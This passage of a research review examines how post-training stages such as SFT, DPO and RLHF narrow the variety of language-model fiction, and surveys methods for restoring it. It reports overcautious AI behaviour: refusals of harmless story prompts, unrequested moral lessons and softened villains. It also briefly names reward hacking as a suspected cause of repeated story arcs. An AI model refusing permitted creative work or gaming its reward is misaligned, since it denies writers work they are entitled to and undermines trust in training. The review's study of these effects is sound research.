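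The evidence that SFT reduces stylistic variety depends largely on the base model's output without an instruction. Adding the instruction cut the base model's *New Yorker* style variance from 3.02 to 0.70 times the human level, and SFT and DPO then each lowered it by 0.18. In the workshop stories, SFT reduced variance more than DPO did, but in the StoryStar stories, variance rose from 1.01 to 1.45 at SFT and then fell to 0.31 at DPO. Variety of style across stories therefore does not disappear at any single stage.

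The base model's short endings also inflate the figure of six times the human level, because an average over fewer sentences varies more. When Li and colleagues used eight sentences from every ending, the stages stayed in the same order, but the base model's variance fell to 2.50 times the human level, compared with 0.44 after SFT and 0.27 after DPO.

To check the embedding results, Li and colleagues counted plain features of the text, such as commas, function words and markers of dialogue. By these counts, the final model's endings varied 73% as much as the human ones. Its style was still more uniform than the human authors', but by a smaller margin than the embeddings showed.

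The three groups of stories also became more alike. In the human endings, the share of conflict and surprise was 17.8 points higher in the *New Yorker* group than in the StoryStar group. In the final model's endings, the largest difference between groups was 3.3 points. For topic movement, the groups converged during DPO. The range of their averages was 0.012 in the human endings, about 0.015 after SFT and about 0.004 after DPO. So DPO can also reduce differences between stories, and its effects partly overlap with those of SFT.

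Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with the base and finished versions of Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. In all three, topic movement became more regular and conflict and surprise became rarer, whichever group of stories the model continued. Changes in style were less consistent. In the *New Yorker* endings, style variance fell from 0.47 to 0.09 times the human level in Gemma but stayed at about 0.4 in Llama. In the workshop endings, it rose in Llama and Qwen. None of the three base models varied more than the human *New Yorker* authors, so the extreme variation seems specific to the OLMo base model. These comparisons include no intermediate checkpoints, so they cannot show which stage was responsible.

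### Flattening or good editing

Less variation can be an improvement. An editor may cut excess emotion, smooth erratic movement and make a story's style consistent, and post-training might do much the same to the base model's overwrought prose. Li and colleagues raise this objection, which they call "professionalization", and give two replies.

In their own *New Yorker* figures, the final model does overshoot the human level toward muted emotion, but it mostly ends closer to that level than the base model was, contrary to what they argue. Conflict fell from 26.7 points above the human level to 12.3 below it, and surprise and curiosity fell from 11.5 above to 8.0 below. Only neutral sentences ended farther away, and only slightly, going from 15.5 points below the human level to 16.4 above.

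Their other reply is more persuasive. The trained models depart most from the *New Yorker* stories, which were professionally edited. Li and colleagues measured the distance between the style of the model's sentences and that of the human ones with a statistic that is near 0 when the two sets match. The distance from the *New Yorker* stories rose from 0.25 in the base model to 0.52 after RLVR, while the distance from the amateur workshop stories fell from 0.09 to 0.02. Part of the rise may have occurred because the base model's writing varied so widely that it overlapped with the human stories by chance.

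The variance across stories also counts against the objection. The edited endings of the *New Yorker* stories varied about twice as much in style as the final model's. Professional editing evidently leaves far more difference between stories than post-training does, although one magazine does not represent all edited fiction. Li and colleagues did not test whether readers would find the model's endings duller.

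### How well earlier answers predict the next

Both fiction studies rely largely on embeddings, which may miss some kinds of repetition. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) instead measures how much a set of answers helps a separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, predict another answer to the same prompt. If the answers all follow the same pattern, the earlier ones make the next one easier to predict.

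An answer's surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gives it, divided by the answer's length in bytes. For a set of ten answers, a_k is the surprise of the k-th answer after the predictor has read the first k − 1, averaged over many random orders. Khoriaty and colleagues call the sequence a_1 to a_10 the progressive conditional surprise curve. A steep fall in the curve means that the answers resemble one another.

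Random characters would stay surprising to the end, so the final score includes a penalty for incoherence. If h is the average surprise of the answers when the predictor reads each one alone, the coherence C is 2^(−h), and the score is D = C × a_10. In one test, ten coherent texts of several kinds, such as recipes, poems and code, had a surprise of 0.78 bits per byte when read alone and 0.31 when read after the other nine. For ten paraphrases of a single text, the figures were 0.80 and 0.16. Coherence was almost equal, at 0.59 for the varied texts and 0.58 for the paraphrases, but the varied texts scored about 0.19 and the paraphrases about 0.09.

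The penalty doesn't always keep incoherent texts from scoring high. Texts of several kinds scored 0.29 with their words scrambled, and a mixture of coherent and incoherent texts scored 0.41, both higher than the varied coherent texts. A base model that sometimes writes incoherently could therefore get an inflated score. On a benchmark of human-written answers, the measure correctly separated high-diversity from low-diversity sets up to 85 percent of the time, while a standard embedding method reached 90 percent.

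Khoriaty and colleagues applied the measure to the four checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one of the lineages that Peeperkorn and colleagues had tested. Before running the tests, they registered predictions that diversity would be lower after SFT than in the base model, lower after DPO than after SFT, and lower after RLVR than in the base model. They made no prediction about the step from DPO to RLVR.

The prompts were 200 general requests to an assistant from AlpacaFarm and 100 prompts from NoveltyBench, a benchmark of variety in model answers. Probably few of them asked for fiction. Each checkpoint generated ten answers of up to 100 tokens to each prompt. Text becomes easier to predict as it goes on, so Khoriaty and colleagues cut all the answers to a prompt to the length of the shortest. They dropped 111 prompts for which this left fewer than 50 bytes.

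| Prompts | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (150 prompts kept) | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| NoveltyBench (39 prompts kept) | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

Khoriaty and colleagues report that all three predictions held on both sets of prompts, and that diversity fell in the same order when they used the full-length answers. A lexical measure and an embedding measure showed the same pattern as the new measure, so the result does not depend on the new measure alone.

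The size of the drops differs from the results for fiction. SFT lowered the score about three and a half times as much as DPO on the AlpacaFarm prompts and about twice as much on NoveltyBench. Yet Peeperkorn and colleagues, with the same OLMo 2 lineage, found the stronger effect at DPO. The training had not changed, so the difference must come from the prompts or from the way of measuring. (Training data matters too, as the Think and Instruct lineages of Olmo 3 lost very different shares of their variety at DPO.)

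Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each study prompted the base model. Peeperkorn and colleagues gave it the opening of a story, which kept it on the task. Khoriaty and colleagues gave it the bare request, without an instruction control like that of Li and colleagues, so it could continue with something other than an answer. Its average score was the same on NoveltyBench and AlpacaFarm, two quite different sets of prompts, while every later checkpoint scored higher on NoveltyBench. This would be expected if much of the base model's text had little to do with the request. In that case, some of the drop at SFT would come from the model learning to answer at all. This can't explain the drop at DPO, because the SFT and DPO checkpoints both received the request in a chat template.

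## Experiments that change only the training method

Researchers who train their own models can vary the training method while keeping the base model and prompts fixed. This gives stronger evidence about causes than comparing released checkpoints, which cannot separate the effects of DPO's loss from those of its data. However, the broadest comparisons of methods used summaries and general instructions, not fiction.

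### Summaries after SFT, RLHF and best-of-16

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They produced the SFT model by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. For RLHF, they fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries, then trained the SFT model against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Their third method, best-of-16, didn't change the SFT model's weights. They generated 16 summaries of each post with the SFT model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest.

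Best-of-16 uses the same reward model as RLHF without reinforcement learning, so comparing the two helps to separate the effect of the raters' preferences from that of reinforcement learning. If summaries grow more alike under RLHF but not under best-of-16, the reward model alone cannot explain the change.

Kirk and colleagues generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much summaries of the same post differed in wording and meaning, and how much they contradicted each other. Karouzos and colleagues later used similar measures. Summaries from RLHF models varied much less in wording and meaning than those from SFT models, but the contradiction scores barely differed. Models of several sizes from a second family, OPT, showed the same pattern.

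Kirk and colleagues measured across-prompt diversity by comparing 500 summaries, each of a different post. RLHF lowered variety only slightly. Best-of-16 summaries were at least as varied as SFT's in wording and meaning, which suggests that reinforcement learning caused the drop, not the reward model alone. Kirk and colleagues call this the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model's answers to different prompts more alike. But they give no within-prompt scores for best-of-16, and RLHF reduced variety most within prompts. Selection by the reward model might have caused much of that larger loss.

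GPT-4, used in place of human judges, rated the best-of-16 summaries highest, then RLHF's, then SFT's. RLHF therefore improved the summaries while making them more alike. The main comparison leaves out the untuned base model, so it does not measure how much variety SFT had already removed.

The second task was instruction following, with models from AlpacaFarm, a public test bed for learning from human feedback. Initial tests found no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures are at fault because they suit short texts, and note that RLHF models also write longer answers. The SFT model may also have learned from text that was already narrow, since its example answers came from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

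### A stronger KL penalty

Kirk and colleagues trained RLHF models with the weight of the KL penalty, β, set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. With higher values of β, summaries of the same post became less varied, and their quality generally fell too. The drop in variety was unexpected because the penalty keeps the RLHF model near the SFT model, whose summaries were more varied.

This result is hard to reconcile with the objective. When β is very large, the model that maximizes the reward minus the penalty is almost identical to the SFT model and should write equally varied summaries. Training may never have come close to that optimum. The test covers only one base model and one task, but it is a reason not to predict a model's variety from its objective alone. It also means developers cannot count on recovering variety by raising β. Some proposals, such as Slocum and colleagues' change to the entropy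 term, alter the objective instead.

### Four kinds of preference optimization

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), O'Mahony and colleagues also trained a series of models in a controlled setup. They distinguished the variety in a model's next-token predictions from the variety among its finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. According to Karouzos and colleagues, O'Mahony's team attributes the collapse in creative tasks to the reward step.

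"Preference optimization" covers several losses, and they don't all have the same effect. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on AlpacaFarm's instructions and then trained the result further in four ways: PPO, DPO, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). KTO learns from single answers labeled desirable or undesirable, so it does not need pairs. ORPO combines the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer with a term that favors that answer over the rejected one, and it uses no reference model.

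The table gives the mean embedding distance between 16 answers to the same prompt, at temperature 1.

| Prompts | SFT | PPO | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 0.258 | 0.264 | 0.246 | 0.216 | 0.260 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.288 | 0.302 | 0.261 | 0.195 | 0.308 |
| Multi-step instructions | 0.211 | 0.209 | 0.188 | 0.202 | 0.212 |
| Reddit summaries | 0.370 | 0.340 | 0.362 | 0.346 | 0.375 |

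DPO lowered the distance by 2 to 11 percent across the four sets of prompts, and KTO lowered it by 4 to 32 percent. ORPO raised it slightly on all four. PPO increased variety on two sets, left it almost unchanged on a third, and clearly reduced it only on Reddit summaries, the task on which Kirk and colleagues had found a large drop. These results contradict Janiak and colleagues' own statement that every method except ORPO reduced variety. Variety in wording again changed differently from variety in meaning, since DPO's n-gram scores were slightly higher than SFT's on every set.

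The SFT model had trained only on instructions, while the four later models also trained on safety data, so that data could have caused any drop from SFT. But ORPO's answers did not become more alike, even though it trained on the same safety data as the other three, so the data alone cannot explain the drop under DPO and KTO. The methods also ran with different learning rates and other settings, and different choices might have changed their order in the table.

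Janiak and colleagues also included best-of-16, which could have filled the gap that Kirk and colleagues left, but the detailed table has no separate diversity scores for it. The combined score for best-of-16 equals the SFT model's to three decimal places on three of the four sets, so it may just repeat the SFT result.

### Giving unusual stories more weight

The most detailed experiment on fiction changes the preference loss. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) used about 421,000 stories for training and 46,000 for testing, all from the same Reddit writing forum as several of the studies above. They treated upvotes as a rough sign of a story's quality. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on the stories, then trained the resulting models with DPO on pairs of stories for the same prompt, one preferred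 to the other. They also trained both base models with ORPO, which needs no separate SFT stage.

Their change is to count a pair more heavily when the winning story is unlike the other stories on its prompt. They call this unlikeness deviation and compute it as the story's average embedding distance from the rest. If y_w is the winning story, y_l the losing one and δ_w the winner's weight, the loss for a pair is

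−δ_w log σ( β log [p(y_w) / p_SFT(y_w)] − β log [p(y_l) / p_SFT(y_l)] )

Here p is the probability under the model in training, p_SFT is the probability under the SFT model, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When every δ_w equals 1, this is ordinary DPO. In the ORPO version, the weight multiplies both terms of the loss.

Chung and colleagues rescale the deviations on each prompt so that the lowest becomes 0 and the sum equals the number of stories. Suppose four stories have deviations, or average distances from the others, of 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 and 0.44. Subtracting the lowest and rescaling gives weights of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 2.8. Pairs in which the most typical story is the winner then have no effect on training, however many upvotes it has, while pairs won by the most unusual story get 2.8 times their weight in ordinary DPO. The method needs at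 least three stories per prompt, because two stories are always equally far from each other.

The experiments tested versions of the training method that weighted differences in meaning, in style or in both. Each trained model wrote four stories for each of 1,000 test prompts. A reward model trained on upvotes scored quality, and average embedding distance measured variety.

Weighting by meaning or by style made the stories more varied in that respect, and using both improved both. Quality fell in two of the DPO versions, Llama's with weighting by meaning and Mistral's with weighting by style, but held steady or rose in the others. The best model, Llama with both kinds of weighting, scored slightly below GPT-4o on quality. Its stories came close to the human stories in variety of meaning and were slightly less varied in style.

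The stories behind these scores differ a great deal. One prompt was the line "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." Three of GPT-4o's four stories were about a new king or reluctant heir who doubts himself, and the fourth put a newly promoted manager in the same situation. The weighted model wrote about a president who cannot bring himself to kill, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child whose family hunts sea spirits, and a young bear prince facing an arranged marriage. Judging by their one-sentence summaries, the stories about the couple and the child have no evident connection to a king, so some of the added variety may come from following the prompt less closely.

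The same two embedding models supplied both the training weights and the diversity scores, so a model could learn to produce text that these embeddings place far apart but that readers would not find more varied. Chung and colleagues partly addressed this weakness with a human evaluation. Five of them read summaries of two sets of four stories, without knowing which model had written which set. They then chose which set was more diverse and which contained the most interesting, highest-quality story.

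| Comparison | Chose weighted DPO | Chose the other model |
|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4o, more diverse | 100% | 0% |
| With GPT-4o, best story | 68% | 24% |
| With ordinary DPO, more diverse | 62% | 26% |
| With ordinary DPO, best story | 50% | 34% |

All these differences except the last were statistically significant. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the judges about diversity was 0.95 in the comparison with GPT-4o but only 0.12 in the comparison with ordinary DPO. The judges could easily see that GPT-4o's stories were alike but had trouble seeing what the weighting had added. They also couldn't judge style, because they read summaries. The question about quality may have favored varied sets, since four different stories give a reader more chances to find one interesting than four versions of the same story.

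### How much of the variety came from the data

Every model that Chung and colleagues trained produced more varied writing than the existing assistants they tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. This was true even of the models trained with ordinary DPO. They were also more varied than GPT-4o when it was prompted to write something far from its earlier stories. Chung and colleagues suggest this is because the forum that supplied the training data has many different human answers to each prompt.

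If Chung and colleagues are right, DPO's usual loss does not by itself reduce a model to the few plots typical of commercial assistants. Ordinary DPO lowered variety in some of their comparisons with SFT but left it unchanged in others. They trained on human-written stories, whereas Olmo 3's preferred answers came largely from other language models. A developer who switched to varied human stories might therefore gain more variety than one who kept the old data and added the weights to the loss. No experiment here tests this directly, because Chung and colleagues never ran DPO on model-written stories.

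Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), from Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), keeps the same loss but changes the training pairs, selecting unusual answers as winners and typical answers as losers. Chung and colleagues tested a version of it on their Reddit data, varying how many stories each prompt could contribute. DivPO's stories were usually slightly more varied than ordinary DPO's, with one exception in variety of meaning. They were consistently less varied than the weighted model's, though they often scored slightly higher on quality. DivPO also needs a larger pool of stories because it discards those that don't qualify. Chung and colleagues designed the rival weighted method, and their comparison used a fixed set of human stories.

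When the training data had at most four stories per prompt, models trained with the weighted method wrote worse stories than models trained with ordinary DPO. Chung and colleagues suspected that the cause was the zero weights, which remove a larger share of the pairs when there are few stories. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 or using the best available stories as winners restored the quality. Both changes lost some of the added variety, but the stories were still more varied than those from DPO and DivPO.

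Multiplying a pair's loss by 2.8 has much the same effect on average as showing the model that pair 2.8 times as often. Weighting and selection therefore both change which preferences the model learns from, while DPO's way of comparing a winner with a loser stays the same. Their success shows that preference optimization need not narrow fiction very much, and that the choice of winners has a large influence. The DPO loss could still have a general tendency to concentrate probability, which a different set of winners offsets.

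A successful remedy doesn't show which stage caused the loss either, because a preference stage that favors unusual stories could restore variety that SFT had removed. Something like this may have happened here. The SFT models' stories were less varied than the human ones, while the best weighted model nearly matched the human stories in variety of meaning. Dividing the loss between the two stages would require measuring the base model under the same conditions.

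SFT may have a similar problem with rare examples. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute its loss of variety to neglect of infrequent patterns in the fine-tuning data and to the model forgetting some of what it knew before. Giving rare winners extra weight addresses the neglect at a later stage. It would do less about the forgetting, since a preference pair can only bring back the kinds of story it contains. Klypa and Cherednichenko also note that researchers often cite SFT's effect on diversity but have seldom tested it formally.

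We don't yet know whether these results apply to RLHF on fiction. Chung and colleagues tried PPO in pilot runs, but it did not work on their data, and they note that a reliable reward model for creative writing is hard to build. The DPO and ORPO models learned from a fixed set of stories. In RLHF, the model learns from its own new answers, so a typical story that scores well can become more frequent with each round. Many of the least varied assistants were trained this way.

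### Openings and emotional arcs

Embedding distance between stories can rise while their structure stays the same. A story about a president and one about a bear prince have different subjects, but both could open with a frightened ruler and end in quiet acceptance. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper at a 2026 workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, examines two such patterns in creative writing, the emotional arc and the type of opening. Diversity in both still collapsed in a model trained with methods designed to preserve it.

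The paper's preliminary diagnosis is reward hacking, in which training exploits an unintended feature of the reward. If the preference data happen to slightly favor a certain story arc or opening, training can amplify that preference. A bonus for distance between embeddings would not necessarily counteract this, because changing only the setting and characters can increase that distance. In Chung and colleagues' scheme, an unusual subject raises a story's weight even if the story begins and ends like the others.

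The near-human diversity scores are therefore good evidence that preference optimization can leave subjects and prose style varied. They are much weaker evidence about plot and feeling, where Li and colleagues also found that DPO had a large effect in some groups of stories. Chung and colleagues' judges might have noticed repeated arcs in the summaries, but nobody asked them to look for these separately, and a summary rarely preserves how a story opens.

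### Variety among good texts

A common objection to this research is that the variety lost in training consists mostly of bad writing. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula et al., 2025) therefore measures diversity only among outputs that pass a quality bar, which can reverse the usual ranking of models. Suppose a base model writes 16 stories, of which only three are readable, each with a different plot. An assistant writes 16 readable stories that share four plots. The base model's full set looks more diverse, but the assistant has produced four different plots in readable stories and the base model only three.

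The result also depends on how many stories each model writes. If both models wrote 160 stories at the same rates, the base model could supply up to 30 different readable ones, while an assistant with only four plots would still supply only four. The assistant may offer more usable choices to someone who wants a few drafts, but its small number of plots matters more to someone who collects thousands of stories, or to a public that reads one assistant's output.

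The objection is strongest against comparisons with a base model, which may ramble or ignore the request. It is weaker against comparisons between SFT and preference optimization, since both models have learned to answer. But the SFT model's extra variety may still include weak texts. GPT-4 rated the SFT model's summaries lowest in Kirk and colleagues' study, and the SFT model's stories scored lowest in Chung and colleagues' study.

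Comparing weighted with ordinary DPO is a better test because the two models share a starting point and a data set, and in most versions their quality scores are similar. The weighted model's stories were still more varied. They could include a few very bad ones despite the similar average scores, and Chung and colleagues did not report diversity separately for stories above a quality threshold. But their judges preferred the weighted model's best story to ordinary DPO's somewhat more often than the reverse, which would be surprising if the added variety were mostly poor text.

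A reward model is the natural way to set a quality bar for fiction, but in Chung and colleagues' data the human stories were far more varied than those of GPT-4o and the other assistants and still scored lower. A bar at the assistants' level would reject many of the human stories and keep most of the assistants' stories. If the reward model partly scores familiarity, the bar would remove the variety that the count is meant to measure.

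## Evidence on harmlessness training and positive storytelling

Harmlessness training could lead a model to refuse dark subjects, weaken its villains, give its stories cheerful or reconciled endings, or write less varied stories when the prompt is harmless. Only the last of these effects is the general narrowing of creative range. A model that refuses every request for a murder story, for example, could still write very different stories about a harmless subject.

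### The missing comparison

The evidence on how harmlessness training affects fiction is indirect. No published study appears to have compared stories or poems from two models whose training differs only in the harmlessness data, or fiction from a safety-trained model and its helpful-only version, which is trained as an assistant but without harmlessness training. In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues wrote that no existing study separated the role of the training method from that of the training data.

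Such a comparison is feasible because researchers have made similar ones for other purposes. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) added varying numbers of safety examples to 20,000 general instructions. As few as 100 reduced harmful answers, and general capabilities did not suffer, but too many made the model overly cautious. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) used DPO to train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models fitted to helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. The model fitted only to helpfulness data did better on tests where the right response was to answer rather than refuse. These studies measured safety and usefulness but did not measure variety in stories.

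Too much harmlessness training can make a model's answers alike. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes early RLHF models that often gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. Crowdworkers had marked the more harmful of two answers, so the data showed what to avoid but not what a very good answer looked like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. However, this loss of variety occurred on sensitive prompts, which don't include ordinary creative requests such as a story about a lighthouse.

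### Refusals and moral lessons

Writers noticed the conflict between safety and fiction early. *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (2022) gave professional writers a tool built on LaMDA, a model fine-tuned on conversations that annotators had labeled safe and sensible. One writer said that good writing is "transgressive", and that a good writing partner is too. Training for either safety or sensibleness could have made the model a dull partner. In *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (2023), emerging writers ran into refusals and heavy moralizing, and one complained that every story ended with a trite moral.

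A refusal may not come from training. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tested models on interactive story design tasks, attributes refusals by two models to new safety filters. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rejected four harmless prompts as "violative cyber content" and rejected them again on further attempts. OpenAI's GPT image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. If a filter screens requests separately from the model, it can block a story without changing how the model writes other stories.

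Moral lessons are harder to trace to safety training. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, Li, Qu and Chang (2026) ran 24 writing sessions with one model, Gemini 3 Flash. They combined four forms (folktale, poem, children's book and novel) with three sensitive topics, such as a serial killer, and three harmless ones, such as making breakfast. In every session they asked for a hero who realizes that lying was the only way to save the day. The model added an unrequested moral in six sessions and softened strong emotion or informal language in five.

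Five of the six sessions with moral lessons were on harmless topics, whereas a simple safety explanation would predict more of them on sensitive topics. Li, Qu and Chang suggest that the model wrote more cautiously and briefly about sensitive topics, which left less room for commentary. The model may also have learned to moralize from folktales and children's books, which often carry a moral. With one model and so few sessions, these results can only provide hypotheses for further study.

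### Villains

The largest test of how models play villains is *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). It covered 18 chat models, counting the reasoning and ordinary modes of some models separately. The 800 characters came mostly from well-known fiction, with 200 at each of four moral levels: moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*; flawed but good people; egoists; and villains, such as the cruel boy king Joffrey Baratheon. The researchers gave each model a character profile and a scene, and told it to perform as an expert actor.

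A language model then listed the points where the performance contradicted the character, and gave each a deduction from 1 to 5. If D is the sum of the deductions, D_m the largest one and T the number of times the character speaks, the score is

S = 5 − 0.5 D − 0.1 D_m + 0.15 T

A character who speaks four times and receives deductions of 2 and 1 scores 5 − 1.5 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 3.9. Average scores fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The order was the same whether the prompt addressed the model as the character or as an actor playing the role.

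Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, but they tested no base model or helpful-only model, and some of their results don't fit that explanation well. Nearly three quarters of the decline came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, although an egoist need not harm anyone. They describe the Claude models as strongly safety-trained and weak at villains, yet Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 scored lower than every Claude model. Negative traits brought larger penalties on average than positive ones (3.41 against 3.16). But among the villains, the penalty was higher for loyal characters (3.74) than for manipulative (3.39) or cruel ones (3.33), perhaps because villains with mixed qualities are harder to play.

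"Softened" only partly describes these villains, because they can lose their cunning and still be menacing. In one scene, a scheming queen tries to charm her way into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had the two shout insults and threats, while GLM-4.6, the best model at writing villains, wrote a tense battle of wits. Yi and colleagues think safety training may discourage deceptive language more than open aggression. The same weakness could also come from SFT on direct, honest answers or from raters who dislike being misled.

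Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, come closer to identifying the training stage responsible. They wrote matched profiles for 211 characters, about half of them immoral, and had five open models act out three-character scenes. All five models scored lower when at least two of the three characters were immoral. For one model, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, they compared the checkpoints after SFT and after DPO, with GPT-4o as the judge.

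| Score | Mostly moral cast, SFT | Mostly immoral cast, SFT | Mostly moral cast, DPO | Mostly immoral cast, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the character | 15.88 | 13.44 | 16.67 | 7.01 |
| Human-likeness | 10.78 | 6.02 | 13.53 | 6.32 |
| Story quality | 32.45 | 26.66 | 46.08 | 39.95 |
| Average | 19.70 | 15.37 | 25.42 | 17.79 |

DPO improved the stories with either kind of cast, but it roughly halved character fidelity in the mostly immoral scenes. The gap between the two averages grew from 4.33 points to 7.63. The paper gives the first gap as 4.53, but its own averages differ by 4.33. RLVR then raised the scores somewhat but didn't close the gap.

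SFT alone therefore can't explain the finished model's weak villains. Harmlessness data may explain the drop at DPO, but that stage also trains on ordinary preference pairs, and a general preference for pleasant answers could have the same effect. If Olmo 3.1's pairs were made like Olmo 3's, human raters' taste could have had only an indirect influence.

The characters themselves may also explain some of the difficulty. When Jun and colleagues rewrote moral profiles as immoral ones, scores fell by as much as 22 points, but the reverse change raised them by at most 3.5. Morality alone would not produce such unequal changes. The rewriting may have introduced contradictions, or a story about manipulation may be harder to write well.

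### Happy endings and missing tension

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, collected 819 Wikipedia plot summaries of lesser-known films. They gave GPT-4 each film's genre and a disguised version of its title and opening situation, and had it write its own plot summary. Three trained annotators per story then labeled the arc of the main character's fortunes in 440 of the human and GPT-4 summaries.

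More than half of GPT-4's stories followed one arc, in which a character who is doing well meets a crisis and gets out of it. This was also the most common arc in the films, but GPT-4 almost never wrote unhappy arcs. A gradual fall made up 14.6 percent of the human stories and 1.3 percent of GPT-4's. A fall followed by a recovery and a final fall made up 9.3 percent of the human stories, compared with 1.7 percent of GPT-4's. A gradual rise was more common in GPT-4's stories, at 13.0 percent compared with 4.4 percent of the human ones.

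GPT-4 also placed the major setback and the climax earlier than the human writers did, and its main characters felt less intense emotion, especially in the second half. The emotion scores are based on adjectives GPT-4 supplied, and it may have judged its own stories differently from the human ones. People assigned the arc labels, so those don't have this weakness.

Tian and colleagues offer RLHF's push toward a positive, helpful manner as "one possible explanation" for the happy endings. They had only the finished model, so the endings could equally have come from cheerful examples in SFT, from raters who prefer them, or from harmlessness data. The lack of unhappy arcs reduces the variety of plots, but stories that all end happily can still differ in other ways, so a positive bias cannot explain why a model would write forty stories about the same lighthouse.

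Later work finds the same bias by other methods. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) treated the characters in science-fiction stories as a network, with friendly or hostile links between them. Links in the models' stories were more positive than in the human ones, and hostile characters formed sparser groups. The models' networks also resembled one another much more closely than the human ones did. Rettberg and Wigers (2025) report in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* that stories from gpt-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, were homogeneous. These studies also compare finished models, so they can't show which training stage produced the bias.

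The endings that Li and colleagues studied moved from conflict toward neutral emotion, so less conflict does not always mean more cheerfulness. Harmlessness data might well discourage hostility between characters, but there is no obvious reason it would make stories end in triumph.

Rater taste is not a simple explanation either. Bissell and colleagues found in 2025 that people judged human-written endings more surprising than models' endings and preferred them, according to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026). If raters share those readers' preferences, training on their choices should favor surprise. But people who compare an assistant's answers one after another may choose differently, and reward models may not capture what readers enjoy.

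### Restoring variety while keeping refusals

The best evidence on variety in answers to harmless prompts comes from ReDiPO, a method that restores variety by giving a finished assistant one more round of DPO on specially chosen pairs. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), who present the method in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, drew 16 answers from the assistant and 16 from its base model for each of 5,535 prompts for brainstorming, creative writing and open questions.

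The assistant first rewrote each base answer in its own style, keeping the subject, to make the answers usable. One of the researchers checked 30 rewrites per model and found that 70 to 93 percent kept the subject at least partly intact. A language model then removed unsafe answers, and a reward model removed those that scored well below the assistant's average.

Each remaining answer r received a score for how little it repeats the others:

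D(r) = 1 − (similarity of r to the most similar other answer)

An answer whose closest neighbor has a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.1, however far it lies from the rest. Two nearly identical stories about a bear prince among thirty about lighthouses would therefore both score low. Both would score high under the weighting by Chung and colleagues, which uses the average distance instead.

Samuel and colleagues paired only answers with similar reward scores and labeled the less repetitive one as preferred, so quality had little influence on the choice. They kept the quarter of the pairs with the largest differences in D, limited how often one answer could appear, and trained with the standard DPO loss.

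They measured variety on 100 NoveltyBench prompts by counting how many of ten answers were meaningfully different. They measured safety by how often a model complied with direct harmful requests from HarmBench. Ordinary DPO, using pairs chosen for quality alone, served as a comparison.

| Model | Measure | Base | Assistant | Ordinary DPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Different answers out of 10 | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 6.00 |
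| Qwen3-4B | Harmful answers | 41.3% | 4.2% | 6.3% | 2.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Different answers out of 10 | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 7.43 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Harmful answers | 55.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Different answers out of 10 | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful answers | 52.5% | 22.5% | 36.7% | 19.2% |

ReDiPO raised variety by 134, 33 and 44 percent over the assistants, closing between 55 and 72 percent of the gap to the base models. Before ReDiPO, the Qwen assistant was asked to invent a monster for an underground world and produced ten ghostly lost children with names like Hollow Echo. Afterward, its monsters included a watcher of broken glass and a spider with a stone body.

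All three models gave harmful answers less often, but the margins of error overlap, so the more cautious conclusion is that safety did not get noticeably worse. General quality mostly stayed the same, with some declines, such as weaker instruction following in Llama.

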